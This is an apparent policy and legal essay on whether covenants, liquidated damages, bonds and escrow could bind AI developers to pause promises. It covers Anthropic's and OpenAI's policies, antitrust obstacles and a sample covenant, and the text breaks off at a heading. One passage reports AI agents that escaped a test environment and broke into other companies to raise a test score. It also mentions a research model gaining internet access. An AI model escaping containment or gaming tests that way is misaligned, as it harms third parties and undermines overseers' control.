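# Contracts, bonds and forfeitable stakes that would bind an AI developer to pause

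## Pause promises made so far and the tools that could bind them

A pause promise is an AI developer's public commitment to stop or slow work on its most capable models if a stated condition arises. The condition might be a test result showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or the absence of a safeguard that the developer had said it would have ready. The work is either training, the long computation that produces a model, or deployment, which means using the finished model inside the company or selling access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival American companies, have made the best-known pause promises. Both are called "frontier" developers because they build some of the most advanced models, known as "frontier" models.

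A developer that keeps a promise to pause falls behind rivals that continue working. So far, there has been no financial penalty for breaking one. Other industries treat expensive future duties differently. For example, a coal company that promises to restore the land it mines usually has to put up money or find a guarantor before it starts digging. Whether contracts, bonds or shares held by a third party could similarly bind AI developers to a promise to pause depends partly on what they have already promised and how much discretion they kept.

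### The promises, 2018 to 2026

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) before OpenAI did. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It named no one outside OpenAI to estimate that chance or decide whether the rival was safety-conscious. Euronews (2026) reported that the company issued new principles without the clause in April 2026.

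Anthropic's promise was stronger, because it covered the company's own work whatever its rivals did. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models by dangerous capability and set required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for each step. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

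Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the commitment with industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot follow alone; a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments; and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

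What survives of the pause is in an appendix, as two conditional promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.
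- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. The gap is deliberate, because Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. This situation may also be the usual one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

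The policy gives no outsider the power to enforce it. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must also approve. Employees can report a violation. Anthropic then investigates, takes "appropriate and proportional corrective action", tells the board if the matter poses a serious safety risk, and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

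Anthropic can also change the text. The chief executive and the officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The new version has to be public by the day it takes effect, but people who relied on the old one get no notice period. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists four revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so frequent revisions don't prove bad faith. But others can't safely rely on a commitment that Anthropic could rewrite on the day it was due to be met.

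By the summer of 2026, discussion had shifted from what one company would do alone to what governments should make possible. In June, an Anthropic cofounder wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, Semafor reported. On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The count had passed 1,200 a day later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarised their request, which committed no company to anything, as asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

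An accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July had given the statement some urgency. The company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to get a higher test score. Amodei cited the incident in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

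Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised to let outsiders watch, not to stop, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He described parts of the second step as legally challenging without government support. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that his company would admit evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The commitment is modest, but unlike earlier promises, it could provide a witness, since an outsider who can see the training logs could one day testify whether a company had paused.

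OpenAI has stopped work more than once. Altman said the July break-in had forced a pause in model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company said it would slow its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz noted. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

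These pauses are the best evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without a contract. But they were short, most followed a security failure or a specific security worry, and OpenAI alone decided when each one ended. We can learn little from them about a pause of many months that begins because a test result crossed a threshold, when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is a one-page pledge, according to Silva (2026) in *Superintelligence Accord*. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so even full compliance would not amount to a pause. The accord currently creates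 no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and a company that ignores it faces no fine. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that the signatories did not rule out later legislation. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

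The most specific promise to date appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before applying it to research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks it as hopelessly inadequate. Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency free to lengthen the period substantially.

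Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long either wait would delay automation, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on a model of AI progress that nobody can test in advance. They suggest that 14 days is a small concession, so a small stake would be enough to back it.

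At the same time, Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to work on alignment. Lifland thinks this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he suspects his model slightly understates the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), but one morning's trading is weak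 evidence about what a long pause would cost.

In the same essay, Amodei makes a broader promise in parentheses. He writes that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind, which no outsider could prove.

| Promise | Who could hold the developer to it | Cost of a breach |
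|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | A rival project, but only under a separate agreement | None stated |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic's own officers and board | No payment to anyone |
| Anthropic's conditional delays, from February 2026 | The same, with staff able to report violations | Internal correction, perhaps a public notice |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody, since it is a request to government | Nothing to breach |
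| Access for outside evaluators, September 2026 | Evaluators can report a refusal but cannot compel access | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI could resume at will | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The administration, by political pressure | Official displeasure, perhaps legislation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic | Bad publicity |
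| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | A government agency, if Congress passes a law | Whatever the law provides |

Publicity matters to companies that recruit on their reputation for care. Securities law might also help enforce a promise, since Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 and investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements. But such a suit generally depends on whether the statement was misleading when the company made it. A developer that meant its promise and later announced a change of plans would have a good defence.

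### The instruments

Courts in common-law countries generally enforce a promise only for someone who gave something in return for it or relied on it in a way the law protects. The public gave Anthropic nothing in return for its scaling policy. A contract solves this problem by naming a counterparty who pays, invests, or promises something in return.

A **covenant** is a promise in a contract to do or not do something. For example, when a baker sells her shop, the buyer may require her to promise not to open another bakery on the same street for three years. If she opens one anyway, the buyer can ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to close it. If she defies the order, she is in contempt of court and risks a fine or jail. In a pause covenant, a developer would promise a customer, an investor or a government that it will stop specified training or deployment when a stated condition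 is met.

**Liquidated damages** are a sum the parties agree in advance will be owed on breach, so that they don't have to argue later about the loss. Suppose a family has to live in a hotel at $150 a night while a builder finishes their kitchen. The contract can make the builder pay $150 for each day he is late. If it said $15,000 a day, a court would probably refuse to enforce the figure, because it would punish the builder and have no relation to the family's loss. Lawyers call this rule the penalty doctrine. It is awkward for AI because the harm from a broken pause might be enormous or nothing, and the counterparty may bear very little of it.

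Winning a claim against a builder is no help if he has gone bankrupt. A **performance bond** covers that risk by adding a third party, the surety, usually an insurance company. For a $40,000 roof, the roofer pays the surety a fee of perhaps a few hundred dollars, and the surety guarantees the work to the homeowner, who is the beneficiary. If the roofer walks off halfway, the homeowner calls on the bond, and the surety either pays or finds someone to finish, up to $40,000. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the surety then seeks the money from the roofer, because the loss is supposed to end up with the party that broke the promise. Having to recover the money also gives the surety a reason to vet the roofer carefully and refuse the bond if it does not trust him.

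With **escrow**, the promisor hands over the asset at the start to a neutral agent. A house buyer, for example, might deposit $10,000. If the sale goes through, the money counts towards the price, and if the buyer backs out for a reason the contract doesn't allow, the agent gives it to the seller. The seller doesn't have to collect the money from the buyer or worry about whether he is solvent. The two sides can still disagree about whether the contract allowed his reason, and the agent will normally hold the money until they settle or a court decides. Shares can also be held in escrow, which could suit an AI developer whose wealth is mostly in its own stock.

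A **clawback** requires the promisor to return money it has already received if it breaks its promise. For example, an employer pays $8,000 for a worker's training course on condition that she repay it if she leaves within two years. If she leaves early, the employer has to collect from her, and she may not have the money. Governments attach such conditions to subsidies, and could attach a pause covenant to a grant or a low-interest loan.

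**Financial assurance** is proof, required by a regulator, that money will be available when a future duty falls due. For example, a town might require a plumber to provide enough money to cover repaving before he digs up the pavement. The plumber can often choose the form of proof, such as a deposit, a bond or an escrow account. The town may even accept his own written promise if his business looks healthy. This is called self-bonding, and it leaves the town unprotected if the business fails.

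In all of these except the bare covenant, the promisor has a forfeitable stake, meaning an asset it gives up if it breaks its word. The stake binds the promisor only as far as the beneficiary is willing to take it. The family with the unfinished kitchen may tell the builder to forget the late fee because they like him or need him back next month. That decision not to enforce is called a waiver.

### What a binding version has to specify

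Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means operationally, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if no one works out the details soon. To address this complaint, a contract must specify four things: the trigger that starts the duty to pause, the duty itself, the judge who decides whether the developer broke it, and the stake the developer loses if it did. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the easiest promise on record to examine in these terms because it is short and concrete.

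The promise's trigger is the completion of a model that advances the frontier. A lawyer would ask whether that means Anthropic's frontier or the industry's, which tests measure it, and when training ends, since developers go on adjusting models for months. A usable clause might name a set of tests and a score, and take effect when a model first reaches that score.

The duty is to keep the model out of research aimed at improving later models. Much safety research also makes models more capable, and an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code is arguably using it for both safety and capabilities research. The contract could list the forbidden uses or bar all internal use beyond safety testing for the 14 days. The broader ban would be far easier to check but a greater burden on Anthropic.

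Anthropic is currently the judge. The embedded evaluators are natural candidates to replace it, or at least to supply facts to an arbitrator, because they are already inside the company. They would need the right to see logs of who used the model and for what, and a contract or source of income that Anthropic could not cut off after an unwelcome finding.

The pause promises made so far include no forfeitable stake. Adding one would require an amount, someone to hold it, and a beneficiary to receive it if the developer breaks its promise. The beneficiary may be the hardest to choose, because the parties most likely to sign a contract with an AI developer are its customers and investors, and many of them would rather have the next model early than collect the money.

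## Contracts with governments, customers, investors and rival developers

An AI developer could sign a pause covenant with a government, a customer, an investor or a rival. Each would have to offer something the developer wants, and would later have to decide whether a breach was worth suing over. That decision depends on what the counterparty loses if the developer keeps training. A customer may lose nothing, while a rival that kept its side of the bargain could lose its place in the market. The rival therefore has the strongest reason to sue, but antitrust law may void its contract.

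### Governments

A government could obtain a pause clause through a procurement contract or a testing agreement. In a procurement contract, an agency would buy a few years' use of a developer's models, and the developer would promise to stop training if the agency's testers found a specified capability. In a testing agreement, which need not involve payment, the developer would get expert testers, perhaps with access to classified information about weapons, and would hold a model back until the testers had finished.

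The United States already has an informal version of the testing agreement. An executive order asks developers for a voluntary 30-day government review before they release new frontier models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the government asked it to. A covenant would turn such requests into duties, though a developer gives up much less by delaying a release than by halting training.

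The agency that signed the contract could sue and could afford the legal costs. Its interest in public safety is real but hard to value in money, so the contract would have to set the damages in advance or give the agency another remedy, such as cancelling the purchase. Ordinary citizens could not sue in its place if it did nothing, because American courts rarely let the public enforce a government contract.

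The agency might well do nothing to enforce a pause. The Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and the president has said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the September accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If the agency used the model every day, enforcing a pause would also hurt the agency itself.

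A government determined to stop a developer may not need a contract. In 2026 the executive branch put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days, according to Just Security. A covenant would be most useful to an agency that has money to spend but no legal power to halt training.

### Customers

A large customer could attach the developer's safety policy to its contract and reserve the right to cancel and get a refund if the developer broke the policy. The developer would get the sale, and perhaps a longer commitment than a nervous buyer would otherwise make. The attached policy has to be the version in force at signing. If the contract refers to the policy "as amended from time to time", the developer can avoid a breach by rewriting the policy first.

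Suppose a bank prepays $12 million for a year's use, with the right to leave and recover the unused portion if the developer breaks a pause. If that happened four months into the year, the bank could recover $8 million, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. Many customers together could do more damage. If customers who bring in a fifth of the developer's revenue held this right, and those who account for a quarter of that share used it, the developer's revenue would fall by 5%.

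Even that may be optimistic. The bank loses almost nothing from the breach, because the developer is about to offer it a better model. If it left, it would have to rebuild its software around another company's product, perhaps one from a rival that never promised to pause. The customers most likely to leave are those that would bear the cost of an accident, such as insurers that cover companies against cyberattacks.

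Huamani reported that on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable.

A supplier might be a better counterparty than a buyer. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of GovAI, suggested that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict a developer's computing power during a pause. The provider could then enforce the pause without suing. But it would be turning away one of its largest customers, in which it may also own shares, and a developer with its own data centres could ignore the restriction.

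### Investors

Investors can offer capital, which developers need in enormous amounts. A share purchase agreement could split the payment, with half due at signing and the rest one year later if the developer has kept its pause covenant. Loan agreements offer finer control. Lenders routinely forbid borrowers to sell key assets or take on more debt, and a breach may allow the lender to raise the interest rate or demand early repayment.

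Some lenders already tie interest rates to conduct that has little to do with repayment. In a sustainability-linked loan, the rate rises slightly if the borrower misses, say, an emissions target. On a $10 billion loan, a quarter-point increase costs $25 million a year, which a frontier developer might gladly pay for a few months' lead. Demanding immediate repayment of the whole $10 billion would be a real threat, but it could bankrupt the developer and lose the lender part of its money.

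A lender has a plausible legal interest in the pause, since a catastrophic accident could ruin the borrower. A shareholder shares that interest but also gains if the developer wins the race. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy may be an exception, because it could lose more from a disaster than it would gain from one successful AI company.

Alaga and Schuett worry that investors would threaten to withdraw funding from a developer that promised to pause. They think the problem is manageable, because if the leading developers all pause together, investors who leave would have to back less capable companies and accept lower returns. This argument doesn't apply to a developer that signs alone.

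Investors in private companies can negotiate special rights, but many of these rights end when the company lists its shares. Anthropic is now listed, so a new lender would be better placed to ask it for a covenant than someone buying its shares on the stock exchange.

### Rival developers and the Sherman Act

Of these counterparties, only a rival developer can promise to pause in return. Anthropic came close to inviting such an agreement in June 2026, when it said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If one developer honoured a mutual pause while the other cheated, it could show a judge the sales it had lost, and it would have both the money and the motive to sue.

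The obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the justification. If two bakers agreed to share a delivery van, for example, a court would weigh the savings against any loss of rivalry, but it would condemn an agreement to bake no more than 100 loaves a day each, whatever their reasons.

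An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. It nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because sports teams can't sell a competition unless they agree on some restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes this exception and adds that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. Developers would do better to rely on the novelty of their arrangement, since they can sell AI models without agreeing to pause.

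That argument would at most win them review under the rule of reason, where safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

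Felstead thinks a court might treat AI developers more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. The second reason is weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument, but a developer would have to risk a lawsuit to test it.

The features that make a pause credible also strengthen the antitrust case against it. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer that stops on its own is fairly safe. Once two developers sign a commitment, a plaintiff no longer has to infer an agreement from their behaviour. If they must report failed tests and open their training logs to each other, they may also be exchanging sensitive commercial information. A penalty for defection is evidence that both expected the pact to restrain them even when breaking it would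 serve their own interests.

A signed pause covenant would give plaintiffs proof of an agreement between developers, which the subscribers' lawsuit may lack. According to Huamani, the subscribers allege that the coordination largely took place on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. This may not be enough, because courts have refused to treat parallel conduct by competitors as an agreement in itself.

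A winning antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. Courts also generally refuse to enforce a promise that is itself the unlawful restraint, so a developer that broke the pact could use antitrust law as a defence if sued for breach.

### Three ways to arrange a joint pause

Felstead calls Alaga and Schuett's scheme the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Under the scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too. All of them resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

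In the voluntary version, developers sign no contract but publish test results, and the public presses them to pause development. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because there is no agreement. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, since money, prestige or national interest may easily outweigh embarrassment.

The formal agreement is a contract among the developers. Each agrees to commission outside tests, tell the others about a failure, and pause. The developers monitor one another, an independent arbitrator settles disputes, and a developer that breaks the agreement pays a contractual penalty. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign. They also note that a developer could break the agreement and pay the penalty, and suggest penalties large enough, and tied closely enough to revenue, to make this prohibitively expensive. Courts also might not enforce such penalties.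 Felstead thinks the formal agreement could well be illegal per se.

With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside organisation. The auditor tests all of their frontier models, notifies every developer when one fails, and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this version especially promising because every developer would face the same tests and the auditor could check compliance to some extent. They hope that separate contracts with a third party would avoid antitrust problems, though they say they are not experts.

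Felstead considers the auditor easier to defend than a direct pact, particularly if its tests are objective and leave it no discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, as a joint limit on output would, and using separate contracts may not disguise that. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers might accept an auditor only if their main competitors did too, and a plaintiff could cite such a condition as evidence of a common plan.

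Antitrust suspicion is reasonable here. Alaga and Schuett concede that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back. If developers used several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up.

### Making a joint pause lawful

The cleanest remedy is a law that requires developers to pause, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Felstead offers several lesser remedies in his 2025 paper and in a shorter article, Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*:

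- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can spare them triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review.
- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. This would protect warnings about a dangerous model, but not necessarily the decision to stop.
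- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety work.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says how it would respond to a particular plan.

A Just Security article points out that guidelines and letters can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and that a letter often takes months. It supports a bill that a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill covers information sharing and, more importantly for a pause covenant, coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address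 one of the risks listed in the bill, which include weapons of mass destruction and loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that seemed likely to increase those risks. The article is not a neutral source, because its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal.

A contract written under this bill would be easier to defend if a developer that broke the pause had to pay a neutral fund rather than its rivals. Rivals who received the money would profit from the breach and might struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose.

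An antitrust exemption is politically difficult to obtain. Senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it had not become law by mid-September. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but in September he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. He described this as his personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of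 big technology companies agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption, but more open to official guidance. This was the most common answer when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, questioned a panel of experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One panellist cited the engineers' case as a reason for agencies not to balance safety against lost competition at all. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared testing and incident reports, but a joint halt is much harder to justify under existing law.

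### The windfall clause

Developers might accept a demanding contract more readily if they signed it long before it took effect. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, uses this idea and is the most developed proposal for a binding advance contract by AI developers. An AI company would commit now to donate a significant share of any extremely large future profits, defined as profits that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm from the AI that earned it.

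According to the proposal's legal analysis, Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, probably allows directors to promise away money that would otherwise belong to shareholders. Courts there give directors wide discretion over corporate giving. Directors who signed a pause covenant would face a similar question about their authority. They could answer that the company received a loan or a large order in return, or that the covenant reduced the risk of a ruinous accident.

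The clause would be hard to enforce. A company with profits on this scale could reinvest its earnings before they counted as profits, shift them to an affiliate, or outspend any charity that sued. It might also have enough political influence to get the law changed. The clause also does nothing to slow development, because it applies only after the breakthrough.

Signing early helps a pause covenant less than it helps a windfall clause, which takes money from a company that has more than it can easily use. A pause delays a company in the middle of a race, when a few weeks may decide who leads, so the company is most tempted to escape the duty just when it takes effect.

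### A sample covenant

A basic pause covenant might read as follows:

> 1. If the Tester reports that one of the Developer's models has reached the score in Schedule A, a pause begins the next day.
> 2. During the pause, the Developer will not train that model or any model of similar or greater capability. It will not use these models or sell access to them, except to test them and make them safer.
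> 3. The pause ends when the Tester reports that the safeguards in Schedule B work. If the Tester has not reported this after 180 days, an arbitrator decides whether the pause continues.
> 4. The Tester may inspect the Developer's computing records and interview its staff at any time.
> 5. If the arbitrator finds that the Developer broke clause 2, the Developer will pay the sum in Schedule C for each day of the breach.
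> 6. The Developer may change or end this agreement only with the Counterparty's written consent. The consent takes effect 60 days after the Developer publishes it.

Clause 2 has the same loophole as Anthropic's 14-day wait, since safety work can also advance capabilities. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause. They don't say how to decide which models count as similar, so a real contract would need a measure, such as the computation used in training. Clause 6 can't prevent a counterparty from excusing the developer, but it gives outsiders two months to object.

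The four counterparties would change different clauses:

| Counterparty | Trigger and duty | Who judges | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The agency writes the tests and may keep some secret | The agency's testers, with appeal to the arbitrator | Daily payment to the public treasury, and the agency may cancel its purchase |
| Customer | Schedules A and B copy the developer's safety policy as it stood at signing | An outside tester, whose findings the customer receives | The customer may leave with a refund, in place of the daily payment |
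| Investor | As in the sample, and the developer's officers certify compliance every quarter | An outside tester chosen with the investor's approval | Higher interest, a withheld instalment or early repayment |
| Rival | A failed test at either company stops both, but only once the law permits a joint pause | An auditor that both companies hire | Daily payment to a neutral fund, and the other company may resume work |

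The rival's right to resume may be the most powerful sanction in the table, because a developer that cheats would lose the advantage of being the only one still working. But if the rival used that right, the pause would end for both companies. The payment therefore has to be large enough to deter the first breach, and impossible for the developer to avoid.

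## Bonds, escrowed money and escrowed shares as security for a pause

A developer that owes a penalty for breaking a pause can dispute the claim for years, or run out of money before it has to pay. Security reduces both risks because a third party has either guaranteed the payment or already holds it. No one appears to have published a draft bond or escrow agreement for an AI developer's pause, but ordinary commercial practice shows roughly how one would work.

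Suppose a developer signs the sample covenant, and for each day of a breach it owes $20 million to a neutral fund. It must also post security worth $1 billion, enough for 50 days. It could do this in four ways:

| Stake | Who posts it | Who holds it | Who bears the loss after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | The developer, which buys it from a surety | Nobody, since the surety only promises to pay | The developer, or the surety if the developer can't repay it |
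| Cash in escrow | The developer | A bank | The developer, and so all its shareholders |
| Founders' shares in escrow | The founders personally | A bank or trust company | The founders |
| New shares issued on breach | The developer | An outside fund holds the right to receive them | All existing shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company |

### A surety's bond

If the surety charged 1% of the bond each year, the developer would pay it $10 million a year. If the arbitrator found a breach, the fund would send the decision to the surety and collect the money, and the surety would then seek repayment from the developer.

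The wording of the bond determines how fast the fund gets paid. Under a typical American performance bond, the surety can investigate a claim and raise any defence the developer has. A developer racing its competitors would benefit if that took a year. An on-demand bond requires the issuer to pay as soon as the fund presents a specified document, in this case the arbitrator's decision. Banks sell a similar guarantee called a standby letter of credit.

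A pause bond could only pay money, because a surety can't find someone else to pause on the developer's behalf the way it can find another roofer to finish a roof.

Many bonds run for a year at a time, and some let the surety cancel after giving notice. A surety that heard about a worrying test result might want to cancel or decline to renew just before the pause was due to begin. The covenant could guard against this by letting the fund draw the whole $1 billion if the developer failed to replace an expiring bond.

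Sureties may not want to back these promises, because they need to estimate how likely a developer is to break its promise, and most developers' promises are too vague for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they had a policy of halting development until they had adequate controls. Four scored 50%, the highest mark, and the other eight scored 25% or below. For instance, xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it would not break its promise by leaving the system running.

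The size of the bond is another limit. When a surety guarantees a debt to the US government, it generally can't commit more than a tenth of its capital and surplus to one bond unless other companies share the risk. A bond for tens of billions of dollars would therefore need a large group of sureties.

A bond adds little if the developer is rich, because the developer still pays what it would have owed without the bond, only sooner. A surety that doubts the developer could repay it will probably demand cash as collateral, in which case the developer might as well have used escrow.

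### Cash in escrow

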